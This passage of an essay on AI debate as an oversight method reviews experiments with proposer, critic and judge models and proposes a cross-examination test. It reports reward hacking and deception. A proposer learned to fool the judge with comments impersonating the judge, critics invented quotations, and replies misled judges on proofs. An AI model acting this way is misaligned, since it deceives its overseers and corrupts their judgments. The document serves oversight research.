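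The two-point difference is small, but as training continued, accuracy fell without a critic and held steady with one. The proposer trained without a critic had learned to fool the judge by adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

When the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate, so the team limited it to 150 words. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It also picked at ambiguities in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won it some of the judge's eight votes, but seldom a majority. Questioning a copy of the proposer would not settle such a dispute, because the ambiguity is in the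 problem and not in what the proposer said.

Letting the proposer reply to the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, adding a critique to the solution helped, and adding a reply helped further, almost making up for the judge's weakness. But some of the shouting moved from the critic to the proposer, which now had the last word and filled its reply with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

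The critic facing the weakened judge also made up quotations from the solution. The 2019 rules offer a simple defence: debaters can refer to earlier text by number, and the judge can trust that the reference reproduces it exactly. A proposer whose words are on record can correct a false quotation without a snapshot copy.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also tried allowing draws, and separately tried critics that did not learn during training. In these preliminary runs, neither did better than having no critic. The result for draws fits the worry that a debater with a losing case will try to force a draw, though the team doesn't say whether its debaters did that. From the result for fixed critics, the team concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the proposer.

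Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, found less need for a trained critic in a 2026 study. It used best-of-N selection instead of training models. In this method, a model writes several answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took more than 50,000 model calls per problem. Raising the number of candidate solutions, critiques or replies shows what happens as each player is optimized more strongly to win.

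On programming problems, solutions chosen by the judge's opinion alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding the proposer's reply improved accuracy further. These gains were larger than those from giving the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in. The reply also helped with visual puzzles. On formal proofs, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so it seems to have helped the proposer mislead the judge. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no clear difference overall.

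The experiment covered 28 problems, so noise could have hidden small benefits from a better critic. Selection also finds only what the model might already write. A model that almost never starts by agreeing and ends by attacking won't produce that tactic in 50 samples, but training can gradually make it more common. In Arcadia Alignment's longest debates, the proposer also spoke last, so the critic couldn't save its attack for the final turn.

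Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found no benefit from replies. They extended the experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* from code and logic to maths, giving eight combinations of models and subject. In each, they compared full debates with debates that stopped after the solution and one critique. They scored the judge from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to how well it handled right and wrong solutions. Full debates scored higher in four combinations and lower in the other four, never by more than 0.05.

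Nobody trained these debaters to win, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. One commenter thought the setup was closer to elaborate grading than to adversarial debate. A critic that isn't rewarded for winning has little reason to withhold objections, so its first critique probably contains most of them. The finding doesn't show that replies are useless against a critic that has learned to mislead.

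Experiments with people have a similar weakness, because human debaters may never have found the most successful dishonest strategies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as finding that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. The study itself says that debate can encourage honesty only if the most successful strategies lead judges to good decisions, instead of tricking or confusing them or dragging the debate out. Unlike those human debaters, the model in the MATS runs had played about 25,600 debates against itself by the fiftieth training step, when the judge had begun to reject correct solutions.

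### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the judge does better when current language models question snapshot copies of each other. None of the experiments described above allowed this. Holland and colleagues studied cross-examination in 2026, but in a mathematical model of debate. The only evidence that questioning a copy works in ordinary language is still the handful of practical examples from 2019, in which people stood in for the copies.

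A test would be inexpensive. A training step of 512 debates cost the MATS team about $2.50. At the same prices, asking a copy of the critic ten short questions in every debate would add a little over $1 per step, so a run of 100 steps would cost about $365 instead of $250. The run would cost more if the copies reasoned at length or if training also used their replies.

The test would need to separate the effect of the snapshot from the effect of asking more questions. In one version of the game, the proposer could question a copy of the critic from just after its first turn. In another, the proposer could put the same questions to a copy that had also read the proposer's reply. If both versions helped the judge equally, the benefit would come from the questions and not from hiding the later text. The researchers would also have to count how often the copies refused to answer, since a critic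 could learn to refuse in either version.
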